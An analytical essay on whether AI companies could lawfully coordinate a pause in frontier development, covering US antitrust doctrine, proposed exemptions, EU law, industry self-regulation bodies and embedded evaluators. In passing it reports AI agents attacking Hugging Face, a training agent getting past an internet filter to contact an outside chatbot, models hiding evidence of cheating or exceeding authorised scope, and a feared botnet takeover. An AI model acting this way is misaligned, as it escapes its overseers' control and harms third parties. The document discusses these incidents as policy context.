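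Courts use the doctrine of ancillary restraints to choose between applying the rule of reason and treating an agreement as illegal per se. Suppose a baker sells her shop and promises not to open another nearby for two years. The promise restricts competition, but nobody would pay much for the shop if she could open next door the following week. Courts apply the rule of reason to a restriction like this if it belongs to a genuine transaction or joint project and is reasonably necessary to it. Lawyers call a restriction without such a transaction or project "naked", and a naked agreement between rivals to limit output is illegal per se.

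An agreement to pause is an agreement to stop developing and releasing products, so a court could easily see it as a naked limit on output. But courts don't automatically condemn every limit on output. In *Board of Regents*, the Supreme Court applied the rule of reason to colleges' limit on the number of televised football games, because a sports league can't exist unless its members agree on some things, though it still ruled against the colleges.

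### When safety is the reason

In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the society's code of ethics forbade engineers to discuss fees with a client until the client had chosen an engineer. The society argued that price competition would lead to cheap and dangerous work. The Supreme Court rejected this defence without deciding whether the danger was real. It held that Congress had already chosen competition, so a defendant cannot use the rule of reason to argue that competition itself is harmful. The Court added that cars, drugs, food and aircraft parts can all hurt people, so an exception for dangerous products would in effect repeal the Sherman Act.

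AI companies that agreed to a pause would be making nearly the same argument as the engineers, that competition pushes them to build dangerous things. They could reply that the engineers' clients could weigh price against safety for themselves, whereas an AI disaster would mostly hurt people who weren't the companies' customers. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient for this reason, but he wouldn't count on it.

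*FTC v. Superior Court Trial Lawyers Association* (1990) concerned an agreement with a sympathetic cause. About 100 lawyers in Washington, DC, regularly defended people who were too poor to pay. The city paid them $30 an hour in court and $20 out of court, which they thought was too little to provide a decent defence. In September 1983 they agreed to take no new cases until the city paid more. The courts came close to breaking down, and within two weeks the city raised the rate to $35.

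The Supreme Court held that the boycott was illegal per se, even though it might have served a worthwhile cause and improved the defendants' representation. It also rejected the lawyers' argument that the boycott was a political protest. Citizens may jointly ask a government for a law that restricts competition, but these lawyers had restricted competition themselves to get the law.

The same distinction applies to AI companies. They may jointly lobby Congress for a limit on training, much as their employees asked in July for tools to control the pace of frontier AI development. If the companies agreed to stop training until Congress passed a limit, they would be in much the same position as the lawyers.

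### One pause in five versions

Suppose companies A, B and C are each about to start a large training run, and each worries that the new model will be able to automate AI research. They could respond in several ways.

| What the companies do | Did they agree on anything? | Likely treatment in the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Each pauses alone | No | Lawful |
| Each announces that it will pause if the others do | Debatable | Risky if they then pause together |
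| They share safety findings | Yes, to share information | Rule of reason, and usually lawful |
| They adopt a safety standard that delays releases | Yes | Probably rule of reason, and the details matter |
| They agree to cap training | Yes | Serious risk of being illegal per se |

If each company decides on its own to pause, there is no agreement, even if some pause because they saw another do so. The Supreme Court has held that parallel behaviour isn't enough by itself to prove a conspiracy. Anthropic's six-week delay was safe in this respect. But a plaintiff would look for earlier private contacts, so three companies that met and then paused in the same week would come under suspicion.

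A conditional announcement by one company, like Anthropic's June statement that it expected to slow down if others verifiably did too, isn't an agreement. But if two competitors published matching offers and all three companies then stopped, a plaintiff could argue that they had publicly accepted one another's terms. In *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939), a cinema operator sent the same demands to eight film distributors, and each letter named all eight recipients. The distributors then acted alike, and the Court inferred that they had agreed, although nobody produced a contract.

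The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can also act before anyone accepts an offer, because a separate law lets it stop unfair methods of competition. In 2006 it settled a case against Valassis, a publisher of newspaper coupons, whose executives had used a call with investors to propose ending a price war with the company's only rival. An essay that asks governments for a verified international pause is much closer to protected political speech than that call was. A company would be safer describing the public rules it would support than listing the steps it expects from named competitors.

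Sharing safety findings is mostly lawful if the companies stick to technical matters. For example, a laboratory could tell its competitors how it caught a model hiding evidence of cheating. Telling them that its model due out in March had failed a test would be riskier, because that reveals its release plans. Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, notes that when OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, they used only models that were already public. He suspects fear of regulators may have been the reason.

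A common standard can delay releases and still be lawful. Suppose the companies agree to run the same eight weeks of tests before each release and publish the results. Each still decides what to build, how fast to train and when to begin testing. Customers get results they can compare, and a court can count that as a benefit to competition under the rule of reason. The judge would probably ask whether the tests were objective, whether smaller companies had a say and whether eight weeks was longer than necessary. If the standard instead required six months between releases regardless of the results, it would look like a limit on output.

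Companies can also use safety standards to exclude rivals. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), makers of steel electrical conduit recruited people to vote at a fire-safety association's annual meeting so that its model code wouldn't approve plastic conduit. They won the vote narrowly, and a maker of plastic conduit sued successfully. An industry body for AI would need voting rules that prevent this.

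An agreement that nobody will train a model with more than 10^26 FLOP for a year carries the greatest legal risk. If the companies attached the cap to a joint safety project and called it ancillary, they would have to explain why the project needed it, but safety researchers can usually work together without a cap.

A joint safety laboratory might be a more defensible way to slow training. If A, B and C each had 100,000 chips and lent the laboratory 20,000, the 28-day training run described earlier would take 35 days on the remaining 80,000. The delay would be a side effect of a real collaboration. But if internal emails showed that the companies had chosen the number 20,000 to slow one another down, a court might treat the laboratory as a cover for an agreement to delay training.

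Felstead also discusses a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which a failed safety test triggers the pause. The developer of the failed model stops work, other developers stop work on similar models, and all resume once they have dealt with the danger. If each company signed a separate contract with a shared auditor, the scheme would be easier to defend than a direct agreement between the companies. But one company's failed test would stop another company's work, so a court might treat the separate contracts as a single agreement among the companies.

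### What legal uncertainty does to a pause

Competing laboratories face a prisoner's dilemma, so an agreement to slow down needs verification and penalties to hold. Felstead points out that these features would also help a plaintiff prove that the agreement existed. A vague understanding would be harder to prove, but laboratories could break it more easily.

The penalties might not be enforceable either. American courts generally won't enforce a contract if doing so would carry out the conduct that the Sherman Act forbids. If a court found the cap illegal, B could break it without paying A and C the agreed fine, and F in the earlier inequality pF > 1 would fall to zero.

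Violating section 1 can be a crime, with up to ten years in prison, but prosecutors mostly charge people who fix prices or rig bids in secret. Private lawsuits are a more realistic threat to companies that pause openly. Successful plaintiffs get three times their losses, and each participant is liable for the whole amount. Suppose that customers paid $2 billion more during a year's pause than they would have if newer models had pushed prices down. The damages would be $6 billion. A company lawyer who saw only a 5% chance of losing would still expect a loss of up to

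0.05 × $6 billion = $300 million.

These figures are invented, but they show why lawyers might advise against an agreement that a court would probably uphold. A pause doesn't earn a company $300 million to offset the risk.

It is hard to tell how much cooperation this fear prevents. The best evidence concerns distillation, in which Chinese companies train their models on the output of American ones. The American laboratories all lose from this, so they have a clear reason to fight it together. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* cites testimony by Chris Meserole, who runs the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group. He said that because of antitrust concerns, the forum's members had been cautious even about discussing how to identify distillation and had not discussed how to counter it.

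Antitrust law is a convenient excuse for companies that would rather not share information with rivals. The article accepts that competition and personal rivalries may also limit cooperation. It is not a neutral source, because its authors' institute supports a bill to create an antitrust exemption and advised the bill's sponsors.

### The request for a waiver

In his essay of 12 September, Amodei asked the US government for "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". But he also wanted companies in democratic countries to go beyond conversations. According to the law firm Holland & Knight, he suggested that they could coordinate limits on training compute, the structure of training runs and the use of AI to improve AI. In a footnote, he mentioned government mediation or antitrust waivers as ways to allow this.

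The replies came within about ten days.

- Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, told an audience on 15 September that a request for regulation together with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", according to Mondaq. He meant that companies might be trying to protect themselves from new competitors. The Indian Express reports that he was giving his personal opinion and didn't name Anthropic.
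- Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust division, said that existing law could accommodate coordination on safety. He promised a meeting to any frontier laboratory with a specific concern.
- Lina Khan, Ferguson's predecessor under President Biden, argued that existing laws already deal with dangerous products and that AI has no exemption from them.
- Jonathan Kanter, who ran the antitrust division under Biden, said that companies don't need to coordinate to make safe products. In his view, legitimate safety work needs no exemption because antitrust law doesn't prohibit it.
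- Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief lobbyist, said that his company had been working on safety with Anthropic and Google for several weeks. He saw no need for a waiver for the three to talk about safety.

Most of these replies address the request for safety conversations. Lehane and Kanter are probably right that A, B and C can already share findings if that is all they want to do. That doesn't settle whether the companies may cap training, and Kanter's comment suggests he wouldn't want them to. Miller likewise writes in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that companies have more room for joint safety work than the argument over a waiver suggests.

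By October, AI companies had approached Congress and federal regulators about a broader exemption that would let them pursue a coordinated slowdown, according to *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026). *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) called the industry's request "a ruse". But the legal risk to a cap is real whatever the companies' motives.

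### What could make an agreement safer

The agencies could promise not to sue, and Congress could change the law. These routes protect companies from different people.

| Route | Could it cover a cap on training? | Would it help against private lawsuits? |
|---|---|---|
| National Cooperative Research and Production Act | No | Only for work the Act covers |
| Business review letter | Possibly | A little |
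| A statement like the one on cybersecurity in 2014 | Only if it went further than that one | A little |
| New guidelines on collaboration | Possibly | A little |
| Exemption passed by Congress | Yes, if written to do so | Yes |
| Government order to stop | Whatever the order requires | Yes |

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act protects joint research. Courts must judge qualifying projects under the rule of reason, and companies that notify the government pay only the plaintiffs' actual losses instead of three times as much. In the earlier example, that would reduce the damages from $6 billion to $2 billion. The Act's definition of a joint venture is broad enough to cover much shared safety testing, but the Act expressly excludes agreements to restrict output. Felstead suggests that Congress could amend the Act to allow temporary output limits, subject to review, in response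 to specific dangers. Just Security adds that the notification process suits formal contracts better than calls between researchers about a new risk.

In a business review letter, the Justice Department tells companies whether it currently intends to challenge a plan they have described. A, B and C could request one to find out how the department would treat a testing standard before they adopted it. Reviews often take months, but in 2020 the department and the FTC promised to answer questions about work on the pandemic within seven days of receiving the information they needed. A similar promise for AI would make Woodward's offer of a meeting much more useful.

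Such a letter wouldn't bind a court, a state attorney general or a customer who sued. The government can also change its position. Private plaintiffs generally have four years to sue, so a pause that began in 2027 could still lead to lawsuits under the next administration.

In 2014 the Justice Department and the FTC announced that antitrust law should not obstruct legitimate sharing of information about cyber threats. They meant technical details such as malware signatures. Companies remained uncertain even after this statement, and 20 months later Congress passed an exemption for sharing cyber threat information. A similar agency statement on AI could easily cover information about dangerous flaws in models, but covering release dates or limits on training would be a bigger step.

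The agencies could explain more in general guidelines. They issued guidelines on collaboration between competitors in 2000 and withdrew them in December 2024, over Ferguson's dissent. Restoring them would do little to protect a pause among the leading laboratories. The main safe zone covered companies that together held no more than 20% of a market, and another covered joint research only if at least three comparable independent efforts remained. Neither applied to agreements that were illegal per se.

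In the first half of 2026 the agencies asked the public what new guidelines should contain, and several respondents wanted them to cover AI safety. Felstead wants the guidelines to explain when a court should judge a pause under the rule of reason. The agencies were still revising the guidelines in July, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026). In September Bloomberg reported that the Justice Department was considering guidance on AI safety.

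Antitrust experts were still asking for such guidance in mid-November. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) reports a panel's answers about a coordinated slowdown, without attributing them to individual members. Most opposed an exemption but thought guidance would help. One warned that industries have long set anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another, citing *Professional Engineers*, thought it was wrong in principle for antitrust agencies to weigh lost competition against safety. That panelist still preferred guidance to an exemption because agencies can withdraw guidance more easily. The panel was small and chosen by a business lobby, but its view is close to that of the officials from both parties.

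Amodei also mentioned government mediation, and a law for this already exists. Section 708 of the Defense Production Act gives companies a defence against antitrust claims when they make voluntary agreements that the government sponsors for national defence. The government used it in 2020 to coordinate medical supplies. The Attorney General must approve each agreement, and officials attend the meetings. Nobody has shown that the section could cover an agreement to produce less of something, so companies would want a clear legal opinion first.

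Informal encouragement from the White House would not make such an agreement legal. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), oil companies that had propped up petrol prices argued that officials knew about their programme and approved of it. The Supreme Court held that they would have had no immunity even if government employees had "winked at" the programme.

A law that ordered companies to stop would solve the problem most cleanly, because obeying an order isn't a conspiracy, but it would protect only what it required. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes a draft under which the Commerce Department could ask a federal judge to halt a model that posed a near-term risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping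 its developer's control. A court order to stop releasing such a model would protect a company that obeyed it, but it wouldn't protect an agreement among A, B and C to cap their training runs as well.

### A bill that would permit coordinated delay

The U.S. Senate bill *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) comes closest to what a pause would need. It would let companies agree to delay or limit the development, training or release of AI to reduce certain security risks, including help with weapons of mass destruction, loss of human control, and AI that improves itself in a way that could lead to such harms. The bill could therefore cover the cap on training as well as the milder versions. Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, introduced it on 23 July, and two House members, one from each party, introduced it in their chamber the same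 day.

Before they began, the companies would have to notify the Justice Department in writing and describe the risk and the proposed restriction. If sued, the companies would have to prove they had acted in good faith and for the "exclusive purpose" of reducing the risk. The bill allows other purposes only if they make up an insubstantial part of what the companies did.

This condition might be hard to meet. A cap on training would let A, B and C sell their current models for longer. A plaintiff would search their records for signs that anyone had noticed this benefit, and a single presentation to investors that mentioned it might badly weaken their defense. The companies would have a stronger case if they chose a short pause with a defined end and kept their sales staff out of the discussions.

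The government could also ask a court to stop an agreement that was reasonably likely to increase overall AI security risks. This safeguard is sensible, but the listed risks include threats from AI development by countries such as China, so an administration that opposed slowing down could argue that any American pause increases those risks.

The Office of Senator Adam Schiff's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act One Pager* (2026) presents the bill as leaving price-fixing and market allocation illegal. But the bill's explicit ban on using the exemption for these practices applies only to sharing information. The part on coordinated delays relies instead on the exclusive-purpose test. That test should catch a disguised price cartel, but repeating the ban in the part on delays would be easy and would remove the doubt.

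Notices to the Justice Department would also stay secret. Some secrecy is justified because a company might need to describe a dangerous flaw in its notice. But customers and smaller rivals might not learn that the leading laboratories had agreed to hold something back, which would make the agreement hard for them to challenge. The department could disclose that each restriction exists and how long it lasts, without publishing the technical details.

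On 13 July the two senators had proposed a narrower version as an amendment to the annual defence bill. The text in the Congressional Record (2026) protects companies that exchange information to coordinate a delay, whereas the later bill also protects the agreement itself. Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reported in September that senators had secured a narrow exemption in the defence bill earlier in the year. Eastland's account of the final negotiations in December lists three measures on chips but no antitrust exemption. The final text was not yet public, so it may or may not have included the exemption.

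If Congress doesn't pass an exemption before the new Congress meets in January, supporters will have to introduce it again. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats will then control both chambers. A sponsor from each party in each chamber should help the exemption survive the change, but Khan's and Kanter's comments suggest that some Democrats will be as suspicious of it as Ferguson is.

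### The European warning

An American exemption wouldn't bind the European Union, where the leading laboratories also sell their models. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements that restrict competition, and it lists agreements to limit or control "technical development" among them. The European Commission can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide annual revenue, or up to $6.5 billion for a company with revenue of $65 billion.

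In 2021 the Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million for coordinating how their diesel cars cleaned exhaust gases. The cars used AdBlue, a liquid that removes harmful nitrogen oxides, and a bigger tank lets a car clean more exhaust before it needs refilling. For more than five years, engineers from the two companies and Daimler met to discuss the technology. They agreed on tank sizes and on how far a car should travel between refills, and each company could be confident that the others' cars wouldn't clean exhaust better than the law required. Daimler avoided a fine because it had revealed the cartel.

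This was the first time the Commission had treated coordination on technical development alone as a cartel, with no accusation of price fixing. The US Justice Department had made a similar accusation in 1969, when it sued American carmakers for conspiring to delay pollution controls, and the carmakers settled.

AI companies would have a better justification than the carmakers, because they would be holding back a technology that might increase harm to the public, while the carmakers held back one that would have reduced it. The treaty also allows some restrictive agreements, but only if they promote technical or economic progress or improve how companies make or distribute goods. They must also give consumers a fair share of the benefit, restrict no more than necessary, and leave enough competition. A cap on training slows technical progress in the ordinary sense, and an agreement among all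 the leading laboratories could remove much of the competition at the frontier. The companies would have to persuade the Commission that safer development is a form of progress.

The Commission also told the carmakers which cooperation was acceptable. They could standardise the AdBlue tank's filler opening, discuss the fluid's quality and jointly develop software to control the dose. AI companies would benefit from similar guidance before they start meeting regularly, because engineers who begin by discussing a shared test may go on to discuss how capable the next model should be.

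## Would an industry body restrain its own members?

Antitrust law already lets laboratories set some common tests, and Congress might eventually let them agree on delays. They would still need an organisation to write the rules, check that members follow them and deal with members who don't.

A voluntary organisation can only punish so hard. In the earlier example, a company gained 1 by racing after it had agreed to slow, and cheating stopped paying once pF > 1, where p is the chance of getting caught and F is the penalty. But a member can resign instead of paying. If membership is worth V to a company, it will leave rather than accept a penalty larger than V, so the organisation can deter cheating only if

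pV > 1.

If it catches half of all cheats, membership must be worth more than 2, or twice what a company gains by cheating.

### The Frontier Model Forum and its planned successor

The frontier companies already have a joint body, the Frontier Model Forum. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. Just Security notes that its members don't include Elon Musk's SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) or any start-ups.

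In March 2025 the Forum announced that its members had signed an agreement to share information about flaws in their models, attempts to misuse them, and worrying new capabilities. The agreement makes the Forum a useful channel for warnings, but the Forum doesn't license models or fine anybody. A company that left would lose access to other members' warnings and perhaps some of its reputation, so V is small.

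In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a stronger American organisation that would test the most powerful AI systems before their release. He thought the industry would have to provide most of the funding, because the organisation would need excellent staff and a lot of compute. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working on the idea with Anthropic and Google. The companies are modelling the body on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which polices American stockbrokers.

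Later that month, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the companies were going ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch the group by the end of the year or early in 2027. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, reported that they had first wanted federal oversight but that a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the Trump administration. The companies had considered several well-known people for chief executive.

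The authority would set standards for testing models before release, reporting safety incidents and certifying outside auditors. The list doesn't include a limit on training, and Stan writes that the authority's enforcement powers are still undefined. On 30 November OpenAI was still asking developers to agree on common standards, so the authority had probably not issued any by then.

The authority's funding could make it reluctant to punish its members. Suppose the three founding companies each pay a third of its $300 million annual budget. If the authority expelled one of them, it would lose $100 million a year and its access to that company's models. FINRA also depends on its members' money, but American law doesn't let most brokers leave it and stay in business.

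### Amodei's three steps

Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), the essay that Sacks and Ferguson attacked in September, explains why he now wants a slower pace. He thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, because models then were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of stronger ones. Today's models misbehave in ways researchers can study. He believes an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk, if companies spent it on making AI systems do what people intend.

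Two developments convinced him. AI had begun to speed up AI research, and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He worried that within six to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

His first step is for every frontier company to admit embedded evaluators. Next, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with government help where the law is an obstacle. Finally, democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to the first step, and Altman soon promised that OpenAI would match it.

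The second step probably depends on the first. The New Indian Express opinion piece *Who gets to set AI's speed?* points out that satellites could count the missiles limited by arms treaties, but nobody can measure AI's rate of self-improvement from outside a company. Someone inside could at least read the training records and ask the staff what a training run was for.

Published reports can't replace this access. Anthropic's reports on its models run to hundreds of pages, but Amodei concedes that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". In *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, Brittney Ball (2026) identifies this as the most important admission in his essay.

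Amodei doesn't expect companies to restrain themselves indefinitely. He wants them to set standards together because laws take time, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. He wrote in his November essay that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution".

### What embedded evaluators can see and say

On 15 October Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had started work inside the company. Six METR employees have desks, company computers and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessors, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic fears the architecture could leak because evaluators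 may also work with its competitors, but Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that the company will generally try to share such details when the stakes justify it.

Anthropic plans three levels of access:

- Evaluators at the first level investigate narrow questions and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological threats, is at this level and is reviewing one chapter of a risk report.
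- At the second level, they see more and can publish without approval, though Anthropic can require redactions.
- At the third level, which so far only METR is known to have, they get employee-like access with similar publication rights.

Evaluators are not allowed to own shares in Anthropic or depend on it financially. METR's team also keeps its work from METR colleagues who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects. But Anthropic still chooses its evaluators, and an evaluator that wants invitations from other laboratories has some reason to avoid embarrassing Anthropic. The planned authority wouldn't necessarily solve this problem, because the audited companies would run the body that certifies the auditors.

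Reviewers' right to publish was hard to negotiate. Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought considerable control over what they could say, though Anthropic later became more flexible. Under Anthropic's October terms, the company can't veto METR's findings and can require only narrowly defined redactions. METR can criticise those redactions publicly without revealing what was redacted.

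The cuts to METR's November report on Anthropic's research went further than those terms suggest. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says Anthropic could redact any non-public information, though the review began in August and may have been under older terms. METR could still publish its main conclusions freely, and it included a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Outsiders therefore know roughly how much is missing, which is more than they learn from an ordinary company report.

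In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz welcomes the evaluators but thinks the laboratories haven't given them all the promised access, because the laboratories have intellectual property to protect.

Embedded evaluators raise p, the chance that somebody notices a broken promise, but they have no power to stop a training run. Amodei compares them with bank supervisors, who work for a government agency that can fine a bank or restrict its business. Even those powers may not be enough. The Federal Reserve found that Silicon Valley Bank had 31 open warnings from supervisors when it collapsed in 2023, about three times as many as similar banks. The supervisors had found many of the problems, but nobody had forced the bank to fix them in time.

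### OpenAI's limits without an enforcer

In their 30 November essay, "People must remain in control of the future", Altman and Brockman propose two principles for the whole industry. The first is to limit how much smarter than people AI becomes, with limits that could rise as safety methods and human abilities improve. The second is to require developers to show adequate safeguards before they pass each new capability threshold. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that OpenAI would base the thresholds on perplexity and other tests.

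The first principle goes further than most safety policies, which allow a company to build anything it can make safe enough. Altman and Brockman argue that even an AI system that perfectly shares human goals might be beyond human control if people couldn't understand it. They write that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than give up humanity's control over its future.

At the first threshold, OpenAI wants developers to show mainly that people can still monitor their models. This could be hard to meet, because models may do more of their reasoning without writing it down, as Brockman warns in Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*. If OpenAI kept to the condition, it might have to stop while its models were still improving at everything else.

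But the proposal doesn't give a level or date for the first limit. Mint's *‘People must remain in control of future’* quotes OpenAI as saying that interpreting the standards will "inevitably require some degree of judgment", but OpenAI doesn't say whose. UA.News notes that the proposal also doesn't explain what role the government would have or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

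These omissions matter because OpenAI itself describes the prisoner's dilemma. The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* reports that OpenAI complains of often having to make safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories follow comparable standards. Evaluators could tell OpenAI what the others were doing. But if they reported that a competitor had passed a threshold without safeguards, OpenAI would have to fall behind or do the same, unless somebody could make the competitor stop.

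### What the companies have actually stopped

Anthropic's 2023 safety policy committed the company to stop training more capable models if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place. A new version, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that commitment and relies instead on published safety plans and risk reports. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that the company would no longer hold back if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

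The company was free to rewrite its promise just as keeping it became more expensive. Nine months later it delayed a major training run, though nothing in writing required it to. Safety policies seem to be a poor guide to what a laboratory will do, because it may do either less or more than they require.

OpenAI announced on 18 August that, after the Hugging Face incident, it had paused some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks, Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*. A larger pause in September followed another escape, in which an agent in a training run got past a filter meant to keep it off the internet and sent questions to an outside chatbot, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*. Reuters then relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra,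 which hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

| What the company stopped | For how long | What outsiders could check |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: training to prepare its latest models for release | Two weeks in August | Little beyond OpenAI's own account |
| OpenAI: its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August | Little beyond OpenAI's own account |
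| OpenAI: most training and testing of its most capable models, and their use with tools | From late September until it trusted its new safeguards | Little beyond OpenAI's own account |
| OpenAI: the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October | No new date given | Whether the model came out, but not why it didn't |
| Anthropic: pretraining of its next flagship model | At least six weeks, from November to January | METR's team may be able to check |

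Some of these measures probably set OpenAI back. The company says the September pause had a "real competitive cost", and Brockman says it halted 25% of its production engineering projects during a security drive after the Hugging Face incident. But the August pauses didn't keep its next model off the market for long. OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August and began releasing GPT-6 Astra six days later. In November, The Tribune's *Human control must set limits on superintelligence, says OpenAIs Sam Altman* cited a Washington Post report that the leading companies had kept releasing advanced models after calling for a slowdown.

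OpenAI stopped because its own systems had misbehaved, which is weak evidence that it would slow down for a danger nobody has seen yet. Anthropic's delay is better evidence, because Amodei says no safety incident caused it. UA.News reports that the company has moved dozens of engineers from improving capabilities to safety and security, is moving more than 100 other employees, and will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied by January.

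A company can also call an ordinary gap between training runs a pause. Suppose a laboratory starts a large training run every four months and always spends six weeks preparing for it. It could announce those six weeks as a safety measure without slowing its work. To rule this out, somebody needs to have seen the schedule before the announcement.

METR's staff may have seen it. They started work at Anthropic by mid-October, before the original November start date, so they could perhaps answer Tech Trenches' objection that nobody outside knew that date. They may not be able to publish the answer, because Anthropic treats information about training as commercially sensitive. Investors are another check. Anthropic's shares have traded since 19 November, and investors can sue a listed company that misleads them about something as important as its next model.

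### How other industries policed themselves

Industries that worried about accidents or scandals have set up bodies like the one the three laboratories are planning. These bodies differ mainly in what a company loses by leaving.

| Body | Can a company stay out? | The worst it can do to a member | Regulator behind it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible Care (chemicals) | Yes | Expel it from a trade association | None that enforces the programme's rules |
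| Institute of Nuclear Power Operations | In practice, no | Put its insurance and its managers' jobs at risk | Nuclear Regulatory Commission |
| FINRA (brokers) | Not if it deals with the public, with few exceptions | Expel it, which usually closes the business | Securities and Exchange Commission |
| Frontier Model Forum | Yes | Stop sharing information with it | None |
| Planned authority for frontier AI | Yes, under current plans | Not yet defined | None |

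American chemical companies adopted Responsible Care in the late 1980s, a few years after a gas leak at a plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Members promised to follow codes on pollution and safety, but in its early years the programme didn't require outside checks. In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, King and Lenox (2000) used the government's records of toxic releases to compare members with other chemical companies from 1987 to 1996, and found that members improved more slowly. They concluded that self-regulation is difficult to maintain without explicit sanctions, because a company can join to benefit its reputation and then do little.

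In *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16% compared with similar plants outside the programme. But in a companion study, they estimated that membership made accidents about 69% less likely.

One explanation is that an explosion wrecks the owner's plant and kills its workers, while most of the harm from pollution falls on other people. If the same holds for AI, an industry body might be good at preventing the theft of models, which hurts its members, but bad at limiting risks that mostly threaten everyone else. Neither study was a randomised experiment, and companies that chose to join may have differed from those that didn't in ways the researchers couldn't measure.

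The nuclear industry did better. American electricity companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) within nine months of the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. INPO inspects and grades every plant, and its president has traditionally announced the grades at a private meeting of the companies' chief executives. The industry's mutual insurer considers the grades when it sets premiums. Plants ran at about 56% of their capacity in 1980 and 88% in 2000. This measures reliability rather than safety, and stricter regulation and changes in the electricity market also contributed to the increase.

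*Hostages of Each Other* (Rees 1994) describes how the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) depended on the regulator. INPO had criticised the management of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little effect. In 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission shut the plant down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then sent the owner's board a damning assessment, and the company's two top executives soon left. Members had reason to listen to INPO because otherwise they faced a government agency that could shut down their reactors.

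INPO also had an easier job than an AI authority would have. Electricity companies in the 1980s mostly had local monopolies, so one that shut a reactor for repairs didn't lose its customers to a competitor. They could share their methods freely for the same reason. The title of Rees's book refers to their shared fear that another serious accident anywhere could end nuclear power across the country. AI companies may have some of that fear after the Hugging Face incident, but they also compete for the same customers.

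FINRA's power comes from the law, which requires nearly every American broker that deals with the public to belong to it. The Securities and Exchange Commission approves its rules and hears appeals against its penalties. In 2021 FINRA fined the online broker Robinhood $57 million, about 6% of the company's previous year's revenue. For an AI company with annual revenue of $65 billion, 6% would be $3.9 billion, or about three weeks' revenue. If evaluators caught half of all cheats, the expected fine would be about 11 days' revenue, which might not deter a company that hoped to gain a lead of several months.

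Misconduct persists even when membership is compulsory. *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct* (Egan, Matvos and Seru, 2019) found that 7% of American financial advisers had a record of misconduct, and that these advisers were about five times as likely as the average adviser to commit new misconduct. Bernard Madoff's brokerage belonged to FINRA, and neither FINRA nor the Securities and Exchange Commission caught his fraud before he confessed. However, FINRA publishes advisers' disciplinary records, which made the 2019 study possible. INPO keeps its plant grades confidential, which may encourage companies to be frank but prevents the public from checking its work.

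An AI authority could try to make membership valuable without a law. If customers who bring in a fifth of a laboratory's revenue agreed to buy only certified models, a laboratory with revenue of $65 billion would risk losing $13 billion a year by leaving, far more than the Robinhood-sized fine. Insurers could also charge more for uncertified models, much as the nuclear insurer does for badly run plants. But customers and insurers would mainly care about models on sale, and might not notice a training run that broke a limit until the model came out a year later. Federal oversight, which the three companies wanted at first, could do more, because a law could require any company training a frontier model to be a member.

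## What can governments require, and who influences them?

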